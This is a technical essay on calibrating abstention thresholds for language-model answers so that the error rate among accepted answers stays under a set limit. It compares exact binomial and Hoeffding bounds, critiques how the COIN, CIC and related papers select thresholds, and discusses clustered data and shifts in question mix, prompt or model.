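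The choice of bound matters more at low error rates, which COIN's users mostly want. In Langford's example of 38 errors in 100 with an overall failure probability of 10 percent, the Hoeffding interval runs from 0.26 to 0.50 and the exact one from 0.30 to 0.47, a modest difference at the upper end. With 400 accepted answers and a 10 percent limit, however, a threshold can pass with up to 29 errors under Clopper–Pearson but only 15 under Hoeffding. The calibration set would need roughly 2,450 accepted answers, about six times as many, to bring the Hoeffding bound down to 0.095 at the same 7 percent error rate.

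The Hoeffding bound is never lower, so it can never give COIN a looser threshold on the same calibration data. However, Wang and colleagues report higher power with it in some tests.

### Is Hoeffding worth using for speed?

Wang and colleagues say that Clopper–Pearson "tends to incur high computational costs" when there are many thresholds to check, and they recommend Hoeffding for large applications. One of the two works they cite for this is Thulin (2013), *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*. "Cost" in that title refers to the extra width of exact intervals, or the extra data needed to make up for it, not to computation. Thulin describes Clopper–Pearson as considerably simpler to compute than the other exact methods. In the conference version, Wang and colleagues no longer cite Thulin but still say that Hoeffding significantly improves efficiency. Neither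 version reports timings for the two bounds.

Computing the bound used to be laborious. The MIT handout mentions a 1955 book of binomial tables that had more than 500 pages and still covered only some sample sizes up to 1,000. In 2005 Langford called the exact calculation "simple and easy", and today it takes one call to a standard library function.

The largest dataset in the COIN experiments, CommonsenseQA, has 10,956 questions, half of which are used for calibration. The language model first has to answer all 5,478 calibration questions. If every calibration score is a candidate threshold, COIN then needs at most 5,478 beta quantiles, which a laptop can compute in a fraction of a second. The bounds depend on m, w and δ but not on the risk limit, so the operator can try different limits without recomputing them.

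COIN doesn't even need the quantile to decide whether a threshold passes. The bound is at or below α exactly when

$$F(w; \alpha) \le \delta,$$

so one binomial probability settles the question. For 28 errors in 400 and α = 0.10, that probability is 0.024, and the threshold passes at δ = 0.05. The corresponding figure from Hoeffding's inequality is about 0.49, and the threshold fails by a wide margin.

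Speed is therefore a poor reason to use Hoeffding's inequality here. The inequality is useful when errors are graded, because it holds for any independent losses between 0 and 1. For example, if a judge rated each answer from 0 to 100 and the operator wanted to limit the average shortfall, the binomial argument would not apply because the losses would no longer be just zeros and ones. Even then, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend a stronger test, Hoeffding–Bentkus, which uses whichever of two inequalities gives the smaller p-value. For 28 errors in 400 at α = 0.10, that p-value is about 0.065, compared with 0.49 from Hoeffding's inequality, but it is still too high to pass at δ = 0.05. The exact test remains the better choice for right-or-wrong labels.

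The textbook normal approximation is also unsuitable, because it gives a bound of zero when there are no errors. It adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed error rate, and both are zero in that case. A filter that accepted a single calibration answer, which happened to be right, would therefore pass any limit. Thulin gives a closed-form approximation to the Clopper–Pearson bound that comes to 0.0945 in the example with 28 errors, within 0.001 of the exact value. Thulin also finds that exact two-sided intervals are on average only about 1/m wider than the best approximate ones, or 0.0025 with 400 answers. The approximate intervals can fall short of their stated coverage, so using one would give up COIN's guarantee for a very small gain in precision.

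### The smallest sample that can pass

With no errors among m accepted answers, F(0; r) is simply (1 − r)^m, and the Clopper–Pearson bound is 1 − δ^(1/m). It is at or below the limit α when

$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

With fewer accepted answers than this, a threshold can't pass even if every answer is right. The Hoeffding bound with no errors consists only of its margin, so it needs

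$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\alpha^2}.$$

The table gives the smallest number of accepted answers that can pass at δ = 0.05, with no errors and with five.

| Risk limit α | Clopper–Pearson, no errors | Clopper–Pearson, 5 errors | Hoeffding, no errors | Hoeffding, 5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 29 | 103 | 150 | 240 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 208 | 600 | 787 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 1,049 | 14,979 | about 16,000 |

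For a small error limit α, Clopper–Pearson needs at least about 3/α accepted answers at this δ. Halving the limit therefore doubles the required sample, whereas it quadruples the sample required under Hoeffding. At a 1 percent limit, Hoeffding needs 50 times as many accepted answers as Clopper–Pearson, which makes it impractical for most applications with strict limits.

These minimums also show which calibration sets are too small for a given limit. MMVet, the set of questions about images in the COIN experiments, has 218 questions, so using half for calibration gives 109. Even if the filter accepted all 109 answers and every one was right, the Hoeffding bound would be 0.117, too high for any limit below 11.7 percent. The Clopper–Pearson bound would be 0.027. On CommonsenseQA, even 5,478 calibration questions, all answered correctly, would give a Hoeffding bound of 0.017, too high for a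 1 percent limit.

Lowering the failure allowance δ raises the minimum much less than lowering the risk limit α does, because the minimum depends on δ only through its logarithm. Going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.001, the value Geifman and El-Yaniv used, raises the minimum at α = 0.10 from 29 to 66. Going from α = 0.10 to 0.01 raises it from 29 to 299. For the same reason, dividing δ among several tests raises the minimum only moderately. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which uses the same bound to filter matches between mass spectra and molecules, allows for up to ten thresholds if the calibration set has 1,000 examples. With ten thresholds, each gets a tenth of δ, and the minimum at α = 0.10 rises from 29 to 51.

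Dividing the data is a bigger problem. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) sets separate thresholds for groups of questions and excludes groups with fewer than 30 calibration examples, since small groups can't pass even without errors. At α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, a group of 30 passes only if the filter accepts at least 29 of the answers and all the accepted ones are right. Salem and colleagues also divide δ among the groups. If five groups share a δ of 0.05 equally, each needs at least 44 accepted answers without an error, so a group of 30 can't pass.

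The minimum number of accepted answers is also a poor target for planning, since even a good filter lets some errors through. Suppose the true selective risk is 5 percent and the limit is 10 percent. With 29 accepted answers, the threshold passes only if all 29 are right, which has a 23 percent chance of happening. With about 180, the chance of passing is roughly 80 percent. If the true risk is 0.5 percent and the limit is 1 percent, an 80 percent chance of passing requires roughly 1,900 accepted answers. An operator who expects the true risk to be closer to the limit needs even more.

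These figures count only accepted answers, so the calibration set has to be larger. If the filter accepts 40 percent of answers, getting 299 accepted answers takes about 750 questions. A stricter limit usually requires a stricter threshold, which lowers the share of answers accepted. If that share falls to 5 percent, getting the same number takes about 6,000 questions.

The number of labels need not grow that fast, because withheld answers don't enter the counts. The uncertainty score requires no label, so the operator can run the model on all 6,000 questions, discard the answers above the threshold and have people check only the 299 or so that remain. To compare several thresholds, people need to check all the answers that the loosest one accepts. Human labelling is therefore realistic even for fairly strict limits, provided that questions and computing time are plentiful. Where questions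 are scarce, as in a specialised medical field with a few hundred recorded cases, a 1 percent limit may be out of reach however good the model is.

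## Choosing the threshold

The upper confidence bound is valid for one threshold fixed in advance, but in COIN's third stage the operator computes it at many thresholds and picks one after seeing the results. Whether the error-rate guarantee still holds depends on how the operator picks, and the COIN papers contain two rules that can lead to very different thresholds.

### Two rules in the COIN papers

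Equation 14, the formal definition in both versions of the paper, takes the largest threshold at which the bound passes and has also passed at every smaller threshold. With U(t) for the bound at threshold t, it reads

$$\hat t = \sup\{\, t : U(t') \le \alpha \text{ for all } t' \le t \,\}.$$

In their implementation notes, however, Wang and colleagues take the largest threshold whose own bound is at most α, and don't mention the smaller ones. They therefore describe a full scan, in which a threshold can be chosen even if a smaller one fails.

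Read literally, Equation 14 never selects a threshold. A threshold below the lowest uncertainty score accepts no answers, so its bound is 1 and the condition fails. Restricting the search to scores that occur in the calibration set rarely helps, because the lowest score usually belongs to a single answer and at least 29 are needed at α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05. The restriction can help when many answers share the lowest score, for example if 100 answers have a semantic entropy of exactly zero and nearly all are right.

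The formula makes more sense for the problem Bates and colleagues study, which is calibrating sets of candidate answers. Every calibration example counts at every threshold there, so the most cautious threshold is tested on the full sample, has hardly any losses, and passes easily. In selective answering, withheld answers are not counted, so the most cautious thresholds have almost no data.

The COIN experiments can't have used the literal formula, because the reported filters accept most of the correct answers. They must have used the full scan or a search that skips the strictest thresholds. The conference version links to the code, and anyone who plans to rely on it should check whether the selection loop stops at the first failure.

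### A worked example

Suppose an operator sets α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05 and fixes seven thresholds before looking at a calibration set of 1,000 questions. The last column of the table gives the probability of seeing that many errors or fewer if the true risk were exactly 10 percent. A threshold passes if this probability is at most δ.

| Accepted | Wrong | Upper bound | Probability of so few errors at 10% risk |
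|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.139 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.062 | 0.0019 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.083 | 0.0081 |
| 400 | 28 | 0.095 | 0.024 |
| 600 | 51 | 0.106 | 0.12 |
| 700 | 56 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| 1,000 | 140 | 0.159 | above 0.99 |

Equation 14 returns no threshold, because the strictest one fails even though every answer it accepts is correct. The full scan returns the threshold that accepts 700 answers, even though the one that accepts 600 fails.

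Suppose the operator had decided beforehand to start at the second threshold, move towards looser ones and stop at the first failure. The thresholds that accept 100, 200 and 400 answers would pass and the one that accepts 600 would fail, so the search would return the one that accepts 400.

The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, so each of the seven has to pass at 0.05/7, or about 0.0071. Only the threshold that accepts 100 answers passes, and the one that accepts 200 narrowly fails. The same data therefore give a retention of 0, 10, 40 or 70 percent, depending on the rule.

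### Why the full scan can fail too often

Raising the threshold adds answers to those already accepted. The test at 400 answers reuses the 200 from the stricter threshold and adds 200 more. A full scan therefore tests a growing sample repeatedly and succeeds if any test succeeds.

Medical statisticians know this problem from trials in which researchers check the results after every batch of patients. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated its effect on the false positive rate in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). If a treatment has no effect, five tests at the 5 percent level give about a 14 percent chance of at least one false positive, and ten tests give about 19 percent.

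The worst case for a filter is a useless uncertainty score and a model that is wrong slightly more than 10 percent of the time. Every threshold then has a selective risk just above the limit, so selecting any of them is a failure. A threshold that accepts 400 answers passes about 3.6 percent of the time, and one that accepts 700 passes about 4.1 percent of the time. Their samples overlap, so the two tend to pass together, but the chance that at least one passes is still about 6 percent. Trying only two thresholds therefore exceeds a 5 percent allowance, and a full scan of COIN's calibration data for CommonsenseQA could try up to 5,478.

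Angelopoulos and Bates give the chance of at least one wrong result in K independent tests as 1 − (1 − δ)^K. At δ = 0.05, this is 30 percent for seven thresholds and over 99 percent for a hundred. The chance is lower in a scan because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same answers. How much lower depends on the unknown risk curve, and the operator cannot easily calculate it.

### Why a fixed sequence needs no correction

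In fixed-sequence testing, the operator orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration data, tests each in turn at the full level δ, and stops at the first one that fails. The operator can then use any threshold that passed. This procedure keeps the failure probability within δ.

Call a threshold unsafe if its true selective risk is above α. If no threshold on the list is unsafe, nothing can go wrong. Otherwise, let t* be the first unsafe threshold in the order. Nobody knows which one it is, but it doesn't depend on the calibration data, because the list, the order and the true risks were all settled beforehand. The search can only select an unsafe threshold if it selects t* or gets past it, and either way t* must have passed. That means

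$$U(t^*) \le \alpha < R(t^*),$$

so the bound at t* is below the true risk. Since t* is one fixed threshold, this has probability at most δ.

The argument holds even if the risk doesn't rise with t. Safe and unsafe thresholds can follow t* in any pattern, because the search reaches them only if t* has already passed its test. In the example with the useless score, testing 400 and then 700 fails 3.6 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for the scan. The guarantee also holds if the thresholds are tested in a poor order, though the filter may then keep fewer answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend testing from strict to loose when the risk is nearly monotone.

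The thresholds and the starting point must be independent of the calibration data. If the operator uses the calibration scores themselves as thresholds, the first unsafe threshold changes from sample to sample and the proof no longer applies as it stands. Quantiles of the scores on the tuning split are just as convenient. In their ImageNet example, Angelopoulos and colleagues preset 1,001 cut-offs but drop those that accept fewer than 25 calibration images, so their starting point depends on the calibration data. The effect is probably tiny, but choosing the starting point on tuning data avoids it.

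The drawback of stopping is that one unlucky count can end the search. In the worked example, the threshold that accepts 600 answers would have passed with 47 errors instead of 51, and the search would have continued to the threshold that accepts 700.

### Does COIN need a correction?

Wang and colleagues say that their construction "obviates the need for conservative multiple hypothesis testing corrections" such as Bonferroni. This holds for a search that starts at a preset threshold and stops at the first failure, but not for the full scan in their implementation notes.

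The full scan can fail too often even when R(t) never falls as t rises. This happens in the example with the useless score, where the risk is flat. The full scan therefore isn't justified by the argument, made in both versions of the paper, that R(t) typically rises with t. A rising risk would justify Equation 14 if the search had a workable starting point, but the proof for fixed sequences gives the same guarantee without assuming that the risk rises.

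The assumption that selective risk rises with the threshold can fail. Raising the threshold lowers the risk whenever the newly accepted answers are wrong less often than those already accepted. Suppose a model repeats some popular misconceptions with complete certainty, so that 12 percent of its zero-entropy answers are wrong, while only 6 percent of the next group are. If the groups are equally large, accepting both lowers the risk from 12 to 9 percent.

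A better defence of the full scan is that, if risk does rise with t, a wrongly selected threshold will probably have a risk only a little over the limit. Thresholds far beyond the safe region have risks well above α and hardly ever pass. A threshold that accepts 700 answers passes about 4.1 percent of the time at a true risk of 10 percent, 0.5 percent of the time at 11 percent, and less than 0.1 percent of the time at 12 percent. With 100 accepted answers, a threshold with a true risk of 12 percent still passes about 0.5 percent of the time.

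So the full scan probably does little harm when the filter accepts several hundred calibration answers. But it only guarantees that the error rate is very probably not much above 10 percent, which is weaker than the guarantee in the papers and leaves δ without a clear meaning. I see little reason to settle for this, because the valid search uses the same data and the same bound, and takes one extra line of code.

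### Remedies and what they cost

*Learn then Test* covers most of the valid rules. It tests, for each threshold, the hypothesis that the risk is above α. The p-values are in the last column of the worked table. The operator can use any procedure that keeps the probability of one or more false passes at or below δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passes has risk at most α, so the operator may choose any of them, even using the same calibration data.

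Bonferroni is the simplest such procedure. It tests each of K thresholds at level δ/K, so the probability of any false pass is at most δ, however much the samples overlap. The table shows the effect of this stricter level at α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05.

| Thresholds sharing δ | Fewest accepted answers that can pass | Most errors allowed among 400 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 29 |
| 2 | 36 | 28 |
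| 7 | 47 | 25 |
| 10 | 51 | 24 |
| 101 | 73 | 21 |
| 5,478 | 111 | 16 |

In an appendix to *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) use a Bonferroni grid of 101 preset thresholds to turn a model's stated confidence into a filter with a guarantee. I-CALM itself is a set of prompts that encourage a model to say "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong. Zong and colleagues calibrate GPT-5 mini on 20 percent of PopQA, a benchmark that includes many questions about obscure subjects, and check the result on the other 80 percent.

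One prompt told the model that it would gain a point for a right answer and lose a point for a wrong one. With this prompt and a 20 percent limit on the error rate, the filter accepted 19.7 percent of the validation answers, and 13 percent of those accepted were wrong. The error rate was below the limit because the correction is strict and the model's stated confidence is coarse. At a limit of 10 percent, no threshold passed for any of the three prompts tested.

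They also test a multistart version of fixed-sequence testing, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed. The operator chooses several starting points in advance, divides δ among them, and runs a separate sequence from each. The earlier proof applies to each sequence, and the failure probabilities add up to at most δ. With ten starts, retention rose from 19.7 to 23.2 percent for the same prompt, and from 25.2 to 27.0 percent for a prompt that also offered 0.4 points for abstaining.

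For the full I-CALM prompt, which adds principles such as truthfulness and humility, the ten-start search found no threshold, although Bonferroni had found one at a stated uncertainty of 0.06 that accepted 16 percent of validation answers. A threshold that passes at δ/101 would also pass at δ/10, so no sequence can have reached 0.06. Any sequence that started below 0.06 must have failed before reaching it, and those that started above it failed at their first threshold. The search can therefore miss a well-supported threshold if its sequences start in the wrong places.

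In the worked example, starting at both the first and second thresholds would give each sequence a level of 0.025. The first sequence would fail immediately, but the second would still reach 400 answers because 0.024 is just below 0.025.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a more flexible procedure, sequential graphical testing, which redistributes a threshold's share of δ to other thresholds once it passes. Suppose the seven thresholds start with equal shares, and the share of each one that passes is divided equally among those that remain. The threshold that accepts 100 answers passes first, which raises the other six shares to 0.0083 each. The threshold that accepts 200 then passes because its p-value, 0.0081, is below its new share. The remaining five thresholds now have 0.01 each, and none passes. The procedure returns 200 answers, compared with 100 under plain Bonferroni, and keeps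 the same guarantee.

They also try a single bound that holds at all thresholds at once, but call its practical performance "quite poor", since it solves a harder problem than risk control requires.

### Binary search

Geifman and El-Yaniv choose the threshold by binary search. Their algorithm sorts the calibration examples by confidence and tests the threshold in the middle. If the bound is below the target, it next tests the middle of the remaining looser thresholds; otherwise, it tests the middle of the remaining stricter ones. With n examples this takes k = ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, each at level δ/k. For 5,000 examples, the correction covers 13 tests, far fewer than if it had to cover every possible threshold. On the seven thresholds above, the search takes three steps, each at level 0.0167. The test fails at 400 and passes at 100 and then 200, so the search returns 200.

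COIN's proof adds up the failure probabilities of the k tests as if the thresholds were fixed, although each one depends on the results before it. The argument can be repaired if risk never falls as the threshold rises. As long as safe thresholds pass and unsafe ones fail, the search follows a single path set by the true risks. If a safe threshold fails by chance, the search moves to stricter thresholds, which are also safe. The first unsafe threshold to pass must therefore lie on that path, which has at most k thresholds. If risk can fall as the threshold rises, the search could reach unsafe thresholds by other routes, and dividing δ by k may not be enough. The algorithm also returns the last threshold it tried, even if it missed the target, so the user has to check the bound that comes with it.

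Geifman and El-Yaniv's published results don't seem to match their stated method. They used about 5,000 calibration images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, and set δ = 0.001. At a 1 percent target, they report an error rate of 0.79 percent on the 78 percent of images accepted, and a bound of 0.99 percent. That is about 31 errors among 3,900 images, for which the exact bound is about 1.3 percent at δ = 0.001 and 1.5 percent after dividing δ by 13. The test error rate, 0.92 percent, was below the target, but these counts don't support a guarantee of 1 percent at that confidence. In a sample this large, the correction (dividing δ by 13) adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the bound.

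Bates and colleagues' monotone-risk argument allows an even finer search. If risk never falls as t rises, the operator can start at a fixed threshold and increase t continuously until the bound first exceeds α. This search can select a threshold with true risk above α only if the bound was at or below α at the point where the true risk crosses α, which is again one fixed threshold. Compared with testing 20 or 50 preset thresholds, the method gives only a slightly finer choice and requires an assumption that nobody can verify from the calibration data.

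### CIC: a proof for one rule and pseudocode for another

Later work shows the same confusion over selection rules. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proposes CIC, which has the same three stages as COIN. Its theorem covers a preset grid of K thresholds with a Bonferroni correction. The implementation notes instead describe fixed-sequence testing at the full δ, and justify it by saying that risk tends to decrease as the threshold increases, when in fact it tends to increase. The pseudocode goes through every calibration score at level δ, updates the selected threshold whenever the bound passes, and never stops at a failure, so it matches neither procedure.

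In the worked example, the theorem's rule returns 100 answers and the pseudocode returns 700. If the experiments used the pseudocode, the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Dong and Shinnou tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA, using 100 random splits into calibration and test data. With the Clopper–Pearson bound and a 10 percent limit, the average test error on CommonsenseQA was between 9.0 and 9.2 percent for five of the seven models. These averages are under the limit, but δ concerns the share of calibrations for which the error exceeds it, which is not in the tables. The "Fail" column counts splits in which no threshold passed.

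For Vicuna-13B at a 5 percent limit, no threshold passed in 86 of the 100 splits, and the average test error in the other 14 was 5.5 percent. This doesn't prove that the guarantee failed, because both halves of a split come from the same pool of questions, and a calibration half with unusually few errors leaves more for the test half. But even a valid rule ensures only that unsafe selections are rare among all calibrations, including those that select nothing. If every threshold is unsafe, the rule will usually select nothing, but any threshold it does select will be unsafe. There is therefore reason to doubt a threshold that passes only after several failed attempts.

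In the CIC tables, Clopper–Pearson accepted at least as many answers as Hoeffding in every comparison, as it must on the same data. For Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA at a 10 percent limit, Clopper–Pearson accepted 52 percent of answers and Hoeffding accepted 38 percent. (Dong and Shinnou call this "power", which they define as the share of all answers accepted, or retention.) The high retention on TriviaQA is due in large part to a lenient correctness check, which requires only a sentence similarity above 0.6. By that standard Qwen2.5-7B got only 12.5 percent of the questions wrong, whereas Wang, Ye and colleagues counted 55 percent wrong for the same model in their version of the benchmark.

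Salem and colleagues also scan thresholds, taking the largest that passes among 100 quantiles of the calibration scores. They divide δ among groups of questions but not among thresholds. Adding candidates can raise the largest passing threshold but never lower it, so they are wrong to state in their proof that a finer grid "can only tighten the selected threshold".

### A recommended procedure

Fixed-sequence testing from a preset start is the best default. It uses the full δ at every step, needs no assumption about the shape of the risk curve, and is as easy to program as the full scan.

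1. Fix α, δ, the model, the prompt, the uncertainty score and the correctness check before looking at any calibration label.
2. Choose the starting threshold on the tuning split. It should be strict enough to have a risk well below α, but loose enough to accept a useful number of calibration answers. If the tuning data suggest a 2 percent error rate at a threshold that will accept about 100 calibration answers, that threshold passes with up to four errors at α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, which has a 95 percent chance of happening.
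3. Choose another 10 to 20 looser thresholds, for example at quantiles of the tuning scores, and write the list down as numbers. A longer list allows a finer choice but gives the search more chances to stop early.
4. If the tuning data leave real doubt about where to start, preset a second start and run each sequence at δ/2.
5. At each threshold in turn, count the accepted calibration answers m and the errors w, and compute the probability of w or fewer errors in m answers at a risk of α. Continue while this is at most δ.
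6. Stop at the first failure, even if a looser threshold would pass.
7. Deploy the loosest threshold that passed, and keep a record of the list, the counts and the bound.
8. If the starting threshold fails, withhold every answer.

Withholding every answer satisfies the guarantee but is useless, so the operator will want to try again. Changing the starting threshold or the score and retesting on the same calibration set would bring back the problem of repeated tests. So would adding new questions to the old ones and testing the combined set, unless the operator had planned for this by dividing δ between the two attempts. A fresh calibration set allows a valid test, but each new attempt at level δ adds another chance of failure. Two attempts at δ = 0.05 have a combined chance of failure of up to 10 percent.

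If the search has a single start, the operator can also deploy the starting threshold under a weaker limit, equal to the upper bound at that threshold. For example, if the search had started at the threshold that accepts 20 answers, all correct, the operator could still state with 95 percent confidence that its selective risk is at most 13.9 percent. This uses no extra failure allowance, because the statement is false only if the bound fails at that one preset threshold. The operator can't do the same with looser thresholds on the list. An operator who can't accept the higher limit needs more calibration data, a better score or model, or a method with a weaker guarantee, such as a limit on the expected error rate.

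## When calibration questions and real questions differ

COIN's guarantee assumes that calibration questions and future questions are independent draws from one fixed source (i.i.d.), which Wang and colleagues call a standard assumption. They test the method on random halves of benchmarks, so the calibration and test questions can't differ systematically. In real use, the two sets aren't randomly split from one pool, and the source can change soon after calibration.

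### Why exchangeability is not enough

Work on conformal prediction usually assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the same data is equally probable. Suppose we shuffle three answers, exactly one of which is wrong. The wrong answer is equally likely to be in each position, so the sequence is exchangeable. But the answers are not independent, because if the first two are right, the third must be wrong.

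Exchangeability is enough for conformal prediction, whose guarantee depends only on how the next question ranks among the calibration questions. The binomial bound needs more. Take 58 answers that would pass the filter, 3 of them wrong. Shuffle them, calibrate on the first 29 and deploy on the other 29. With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the threshold passes only if all 29 calibration answers are right, so all three errors have to fall in the second half. The probability of that is

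$$\frac{29 \cdot 28 \cdot 27}{58 \cdot 57 \cdot 56} \approx 0.12.$$

In those cases the threshold passes and 10.3 percent of the deployed answers are wrong. The bound applies to the error rate of a source that can supply answers indefinitely, and a shuffled set of 58 answers has no such source. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that this happens at most 5 percent of the time with the remaining answers.

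De Finetti showed in the 1930s that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from a single source picked at random. Suppose all of a company's questions come from one of two equally likely sources, one where 5 percent of accepted answers are wrong and one where 15 percent are. The first accepted answer is wrong with probability 10 percent. If it is wrong, the probability that the second is wrong rises to 12.5 percent, because the error makes the worse source more likely. The answers are dependent only because the source is unknown.

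The guarantee still holds under this kind of dependence. For each possible source, calibration fails with probability at most δ, so the average failure probability over the sources is also at most δ. The operator doesn't need to know which source the questions come from, as long as calibration and future questions come from the same one.

### What a random split can show

A benchmark split at random is like the pile of 58 answers. Suppose M answers in the whole benchmark would pass at a fixed threshold and K of them are wrong. If m of the M fall in the calibration half, the number of errors w among them follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement:

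$$\Pr(w \mid m) = \frac{\binom{K}{w}\binom{M-K}{m-w}}{\binom{M}{m}}.$$

The number of errors in a random half of the benchmark varies less than a binomial count. With 80 errors among 800 answers, a random 400 contain 29 or fewer errors about 0.7 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent under the binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson bound is therefore more cautious than it needs to be for the benchmark as a whole. But the test half can have a higher error rate than the whole benchmark. If the calibration half contains 29 errors, the test half contains the other 51, an error rate of 12.8 percent.

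Neither figure is evidence about future users' questions. If the benchmark's questions were independent draws from the users' questions, both halves would be too, and the usual guarantee would apply. Benchmarks are rarely built that way, because people write the questions for the purpose and discard the ones they find unsuitable.

Mariya's medical tests show that a random split is a poor guide to performance on new data. Within each benchmark, conformal prediction came within 0.6 percentage points of its target coverage in all 24 settings. But a fixed rule that accepts an answer when Qwen2.5-7B gives it a probability above 0.99 would accept 69 percent of answers on the English questions, of which 34 percent are wrong. On the Arabic questions it would accept 55 percent, of which 48 percent are wrong. The two benchmarks also differ in subject, level and number of options, so language may not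 be the cause. An operator who carried the threshold from the English questions to the Arabic ones would have the higher error rate regardless.

### Scores that depend on random samples

A score computed from random samples, such as semantic entropy, is not the fixed function of the question that COIN's proof assumes. Counting the randomness as part of the data repairs the proof. Let ξᵢ stand for all the random numbers the system uses on question i, and let the data point be

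$$D_i = (X_i,\, Y_i^*,\, \xi_i),$$

where Xᵢ is the question and Yᵢ* the reference answer. The score and the correctness label are now both fixed functions of Dᵢ, and with fresh random numbers for each question the binomial argument goes through unchanged.

If the deployed system resamples whenever an answer fails the filter, its filter differs from the one the operator calibrated.

### Clustered questions

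Calibration questions often come in groups, such as ten about each document, several from each customer, or many rewordings of one query. Answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, so they give less information than the same number of independent answers.

Suppose 400 accepted calibration answers come from 100 questions, each asked in four wordings, and the model gets all four wordings right or all four wrong. If it fails on 7 of the 100 questions, the operator counts 28 errors in 400 and computes a bound of 9.5 percent. But only 100 of the results are independent, and the bound for 7 errors in 100 is 12.7 percent. If the true risk were exactly 10 percent, a threshold would pass the operator's test about 21 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent if all 400 answers were independent.

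Most groups are less uniform than this. A standard formula from survey sampling says that m answers in groups of size c are worth about

$$\frac{m}{1 + (c-1)r}$$

independent ones, where r is the correlation of correctness within a group. With groups of four and r = 0.3, 400 answers are worth about 210. The warning sign is that errors bunch together, with a few documents or customers accounting for most of them.

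The simplest fix is to keep one randomly chosen question from each group. But if users ask some questions far more often than others, the guarantee will then cover the set of distinct questions, not real traffic. An operator with a large log of real traffic can avoid this problem by drawing each calibration question separately at random from the log. Repeats in that sample are harmless because they occur as often as they do in the traffic.

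### A changed mix of questions

Even if the model handles each type of question exactly as before, the selective risk changes when the mix does. Let s_g be the share of accepted answers that belong to type g, and R_g the selective risk for that type. Then

$$R(t) = \sum_g s_g R_g.$$

Suppose there are two types of question, easy and hard, with selective risks of 0.04 and 0.20. At calibration, easy questions make up 90 percent of accepted answers and hard questions 10 percent, so the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.056. Later the shares become 60 and 40 percent, and the risk rises to 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.104. The filter now exceeds a 10 percent limit that it met at calibration, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. The risk exceeds this limit whenever hard questions make up more than 37.5 percent of accepted answers.

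These are shares of accepted answers, and the mix of all questions asked has to change more to produce the same shift. If the filter accepts answers to 60 percent of easy questions and 20 percent of hard ones, the hard share of all questions must have risen from 25 to 67 percent. Retention would then have fallen from 50 to 33 percent, and the operator can see this drop without labelling any answers.

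Salem and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on ARC Challenge, a benchmark of 1,172 school science questions. They calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, with α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, then tested it on a set in which 50 percent of the questions were hard and 17 percent were easy. They first defined difficulty by the deployed model's own uncertainty score. This is somewhat circular, because a shift towards hard questions is then a shift towards high scores, so they repeated the test with difficulty defined by another model's score. The table gives the share of trials in which the test error rate exceeded 10 percent.

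| Model | Same mix | More hard questions, own score | More hard questions, another model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 39% |

For Qwen3-4B in the 47 percent case, the error rate averaged 9.9 percent, so the filter met the limit on average but exceeded it in almost half the trials. The breaches with an unchanged mix more likely came from chance variation in a test half of 586 questions and from Salem and colleagues' full scan of 100 thresholds. They attribute these breaches to a loose bound on a small calibration set, but a looser bound would cause fewer breaches.

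A more extreme change led to a higher error rate. Again using another model to define difficulty, they calibrated Qwen3-4B only on easy questions and applied the threshold to hard ones, and 23 percent of accepted answers were wrong.

Some thresholds transfer better to new questions. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) studies long answers in which the system makes uncertain details vaguer. Thresholds set on LongFact, a benchmark of factual writing, kept the error rate on a second such benchmark, FactScore, broadly in line with the targets, though the trade-off between errors and detail was worse than on LongFact. These results are averages over several models, so individual models may have missed their targets.

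The effect of a shift depends largely on whether answers with a given uncertainty score are still wrong as often as before. If they are, a new mix of questions can raise the selective risk only to a limited extent, because that risk is an average over all scores up to the threshold. It can't exceed the error rate at the worst of those scores, which is usually the threshold itself. For example, if the error rate is highest at the threshold and is 25 percent there, no change of mix can push the risk above 25 percent. This limit doesn't hold when the model becomes confidently wrong about a new topic, or when the right answer changes over time and the model keeps giving the old one.

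### A changed model or prompt

A new model version or prompt can change the meaning of every score. Salem and colleagues calibrated Qwen3-4B with a standard prompt, then switched to one asking for step-by-step reasoning. With the old threshold, 20.3 percent of accepted answers were wrong, twice the limit. Recalibrating with the new prompt reduced this to 6.7 percent, but retention fell from 67 to 36 percent. Another prompt, in formal academic language, made almost no difference.

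The paper attributes the failure to the higher uncertainty scores from the reasoning prompt, but higher scores alone would only have made the filter stricter. Retention did fall, from 87 percent with the standard prompt to 67 percent with the reasoning prompt, yet the error rate rose, so answers with the same score must have become less reliable.

After such a change, the same questions get different scores or answers. An operator can check for it by running a fixed set of questions through the system at regular intervals, which would also reveal a supplier's unannounced update.

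After an update, the operator can often reuse the calibration questions with new answers, scores and correctness labels. This is valid if nobody used those questions to choose the update, though each further calibration at level δ adds its own chance of failure. The new model must also not have been trained on the questions. Otherwise it will do better on them than on future questions, and the bound will be too low. Public benchmarks are especially risky for this reason.

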